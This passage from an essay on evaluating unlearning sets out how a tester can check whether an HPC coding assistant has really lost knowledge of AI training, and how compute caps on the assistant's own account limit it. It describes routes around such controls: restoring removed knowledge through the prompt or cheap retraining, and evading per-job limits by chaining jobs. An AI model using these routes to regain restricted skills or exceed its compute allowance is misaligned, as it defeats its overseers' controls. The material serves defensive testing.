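6. If the data set is too large to process at every step, each processor can use a random sample of its share, as in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Suppose the formula is y = wx, the error is (wx − y)², and the examples (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8). At w = 1, the four gradients are −2, −8, −18 and −32. One processor adds the first two to get −10, and the other adds the last two to get −50. The total is −60, so the average is −15. With α = 0.05, both processors move w from 1 to 1.75, towards the correct value of 2.

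The algebra also shows that a common mistake, averaging the processors' averages, gives the wrong result when they hold different numbers of examples. If one processor has three of the examples and the other has one, their averages are −9.3 and −32. The average of those is −20.7 instead of −15, so the processors must exchange sums.

The derivation does not give the step size α. In this example the curvature is 15, so any α below 2/15 works, but nobody can calculate the limit in advance for a language model. An assistant that is good at HPC will therefore probably get the gradients right, and the tester will learn more from the final loss than from the gradients.

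### Supplying it in the prompt

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt, so that the assistant doesn't have to derive it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues more generally that even perfect unlearning cannot control what a model does with knowledge in its prompt, so developers would also have to filter content while the model is in use.

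HPC assistants routinely put documents into their prompts. Shahin and Alsmadi describe a system that collects documentation every 24 hours from 35 starting pages, including those for PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA. It places the five most relevant passages, up to 3,000 characters total, before the user's question. The tester should therefore examine the whole product, including its search tools, as well as the model alone.

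An assistant might fail to use an AI training manual because it is bad at using manuals in general. A tester can check this by also giving it the manual for an unfamiliar simulation library. If it cannot use either manual, it is a poor HPC assistant, regardless of what it knows about AI.

Documents help most when the reader already has the background. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several Python functions as examples and 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved a few, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model talkie turned a program that encodes text into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. A scientific assistant already has a background in Python, MPI and calculus, so a manual would help it much more.

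A developer who runs the assistant as a service can limit this route. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to sensitive reference material only for trusted users.

### Measuring how much retraining restores the skill

If outsiders can change the assistant's weights, the tester should measure how much training brings the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues' procedure is a reasonable template. They did four training runs, each with two passes over the restricted text. Two runs updated every parameter, and two updated only a small set of added parameters. The training took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs.

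The number of tokens a model needs to relearn a subject means little unless it is compared with the number needed by a model that never saw it. In some of the small models in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), learning a skill for the first time took 5 to 20 times as many tokens as regaining it after researchers had removed it. A model that relearns much faster than one learning for the first time has probably kept some of the knowledge. In the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the unlearned model needed only 14 percent of the tokens that a model trained on strictly filtered data did, far below the pass mark.

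The comparison does not always work. For a grammatical skill in models trained on web text, the ratio in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* was only 0.8 to 2.7. Slow relearning can also have another cause. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that the longer a network was trained to suppress some rules, the longer the network took to relearn them. The study's reference was the same network with random weights. An assistant would beat that reference too easily, because a random network first has to learn language.

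The tester should retrain a second copy of the assistant on harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten answers came back after training on sentences of the same form about different things, but not after training on the same topic in another form, so the tester could use ordinary HPC questions written in the style of the direct questions. If knowledge of AI training returns, the developer had only hidden it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed a similar check with Wikipedia text. The method in *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which tries to make a model forget everything outside a chosen field, was less resistant. After retraining on only 400 ordinary examples, about 40 percent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

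### Matched HPC tasks

Each HPC task should use the same technique as a training task. In the stencil code, the assistant overlaps a halo exchange with computation, as a training program does with gradient averaging. The distributed solver needs sums over all processes at every iteration, as data-parallel training does. The kernel task might be to compute the logarithm of a sum of exponentials for each row of a matrix in one pass, which is the main difficulty in writing an attention kernel. The tester checks each program's output against that of a slow, simple version, then times the program.

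Removing even a small subject from a model can also weaken its broader skills. When Zhao and colleagues made one model forget the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, its score fell from 71.8 to 51.9 percent on a general coding test and from 82.2 to 53.3 percent on a mathematics test. Averaged over the 20 algorithms, the same model lost 6 points in coding and 14 in mathematics.

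Detecting a small loss takes many tasks. If both twins solve about 70 percent, the tester needs roughly 650 tasks of each type to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points, or fewer if both get the same tasks. The tester should also report results on GPU communication separately, since much of the text about it comes from AI training, and good results on old Fortran programs could hide a loss in that area.

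### Whether a narrow assistant needs broad training

Such a loss could also arise because some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task. A network receives 64 random bits and 4 control bits. Each control bit, when on, selects its own group of 4 random bits, and the network must determine whether the selected bits contain an odd number of ones. The answer depends on 4 random bits when one control bit is on, and on 16 when all four are on.

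None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-bit version had learned it after 2 billion examples. When the training data also included the four simpler versions, 27 of 40 learned the 16-bit one, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably learned the small groups first and then combined the answers.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The result would be a problem for a scientific assistant only if HPC skills depended on knowledge of AI training. Mostly, AI training depends on HPC skills, because its engineering combines collectives, kernels and checkpoints with some knowledge of machine learning. A model trained without machine-learning text should therefore still become good at HPC, as long as its training data includes general text. It needs that text because,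 in *Exclusive Unlearning*, a model trained from scratch on only the material to be kept did not even learn basic language.

The study suggests that once an assistant has mastered the components, it may need very little text to learn how to combine them, so a small leak or a short retraining run could be enough.

Cutting the skill out of a finished network is also unreliable. When Michaud and colleagues removed as many neurons as possible from small networks while keeping one skill, another skill often remained partly recoverable. An extra round of training that pushed unneeded connections towards zero solved this problem there. They also took a language model with 1 billion parameters and removed the parts that seemed least important for predicting Python code. After some further training, it performed about as well as a model with parts removed at random. The skill evidently did not sit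 in a few identifiable places, so a tester should not accept a claim that the "training neurons" have been deleted without the retraining test.

### Denying means instead of knowledge

A computing centre can let the assistant know everything about AI training but deny it the means to carry it out, such as computing time, access to the cluster or permission to launch long jobs. This works however the assistant acquired its knowledge, and it leaves its supercomputing skill intact. It is also easy to test by having the assistant submit a forbidden job and checking whether the scheduler rejects it.

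The limit has to apply to the assistant's own account, because a general limit low enough to prevent the training of a model like Apertus would also prevent major science. The cosmology simulation on Frontier used about 7 million GPU-hours, slightly more than Apertus did. An assistant that writes and debugs programs needs much less. Its limit could be 10²² operations, for example, which is about 7,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. People could still launch larger jobs themselves after reviewing the code. The limit must cover total use, because a limit on the length of each job is easy to get around by chaining jobs automatically, as the CSCS engineers did to train Apertus.

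These controls work only on machines whose owners enforce them. A user can take the assistant's program to another cluster, and a reviewer may not notice that a fluid simulation also trains a large network. A model without the knowledge lacks it wherever it runs, even if somebody steals the weights. This is the best argument for removing the knowledge, but giving the model a manual or retraining it for a few hundred dollars can undo much of the effect.

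Restricting knowledge and restricting computing time can reinforce each other where the knowledge comes only from experiments. An assistant that doesn't know a good learning rate has to search for one, and comparing four values on a model the size of Apertus would take nearly seven times the computing time the cap allows. A user could type the right value into the prompt, but the assistant would still lack the computing time to train the model.
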